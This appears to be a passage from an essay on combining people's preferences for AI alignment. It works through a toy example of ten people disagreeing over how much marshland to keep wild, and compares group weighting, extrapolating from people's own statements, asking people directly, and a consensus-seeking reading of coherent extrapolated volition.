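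Demographic groups are one way to decide who resembles whom, but each group then needs a weight. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) compares three options for combining groups' predicted answers to survey questions. Suppose the six people who want 3 are one group and the four who want 8 are another. Weighting the groups by population gives 5.0, weighting them equally gives 5.5, and using a formula that favours smaller groups gives 6.0.

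Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have a say at every stage of AI development, including the choice of training data. They argue that the weights of different groups should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that deliberates with advice from experts. This is better than leaving the decision to a company, but it is partly circular, because someone must already have decided how to count the votes. In the example, the six would vote for population weights and the four for the formula that favours small groups. Yudkowsky holds that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", which makes equal weight for each person the natural starting point.

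It is usually safer to extrapolate from what a person has said than from what other people have said. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives the example of someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not come to harm. That person will probably also agree that dogs should not come to harm. If Carla had once written that draining the marsh was a disgrace, her statement would give the reader a much better reason to count her with Ana than a shared childhood address would.

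Several projects make this kind of guess about individuals. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model use a participant's earlier statements to predict, from 0 to 100, how much they would agree with a recommendation. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trains language models to stand in for absent people in a group seeking consensus. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested simulated stakeholders in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The tool raised views that participants hadn't considered, though some of its answers were too general. A simulation of Dev based only on his ten casual texts might copy him faithfully and still ask for 3, because it would not have reflected either.

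*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) calls the missing step "volition learning" and distinguishes it from learning people's current preferences. It suggests assuming that what people say when asked reflects their volition better than what an AI infers from their behaviour. This supports giving Ana's letters more weight than her casual texts, but nobody asked her for the letters, and she wrote them to get a result. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, but objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It proposes starting from a fixed minimum that includes honesty and competence, and developers can already check parts of that minimum.

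### Asking people directly

When people are alive, the simplest way to find out whether Carla and Dev agree with Ana and Ben is to ask them. Asking all ten gives the right average in both versions of the example, as long as they have time to think first. If they had to answer immediately, most of them might say 3.

Asking only the people who wrote letters is much less useful. Ana and Ben might admit that they really want 8, especially if the AI told them it would use their answers only to understand their reasons. The AI would then get 4.0, the same result it gets by correcting the letters. It is more important to learn what the eight silent people want, but asking two of them at random leaves a 54% chance of missing both Carla and Dev. The AI would do better to start with people who have mentioned the marsh.

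The AI can use this rule only if it can find people, they are willing to answer, and the decision can wait. It also has to give them little reason to exaggerate. It can't ask the dead, but living people's answers can help it interpret what the dead left behind. Suppose it interviewed 200 living people who had mentioned a lost marsh or wood in passing, and after thinking about it, 60 wanted 8 and the rest wanted 3. It could then assume a 30% chance that someone who made a similar remark in an old diary would have wanted 8. For two dead people like Carla and Dev, that would put the average at 4.3.

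### Why CEV might not choose the average

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns against confusing a rule for combining preferences with the goal the rule is supposed to serve. The 5.0 in the example is only a convenient benchmark, and none of the ten people would choose that amount of wilderness.

Under CEV, the AI would look for agreement instead. On reflection, all ten people would want to protect at least three units of wild land, and nobody would mind if the AI used the last two. They would disagree about the five in between. Giving objections extra force, as Yudkowsky suggested, doesn't settle the disagreement by itself, since four people would hate to lose the land and six might hate to be kept off it. But the AI can build on a marsh later, and it may not be able to restore one it has drained. To keep people's options open, it might leave eight units alone for now.

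Exaggeration could do more damage under a rule that gives objections extra force than it does to an average. Ana's and Ben's letters object to any use of the last two units, though Ana and Ben would be happy to give them up. Their exaggeration adds 0.4 to the average. Under the other rule, their two insincere objections might be enough to stop the AI from using land that nobody wants to keep wild.
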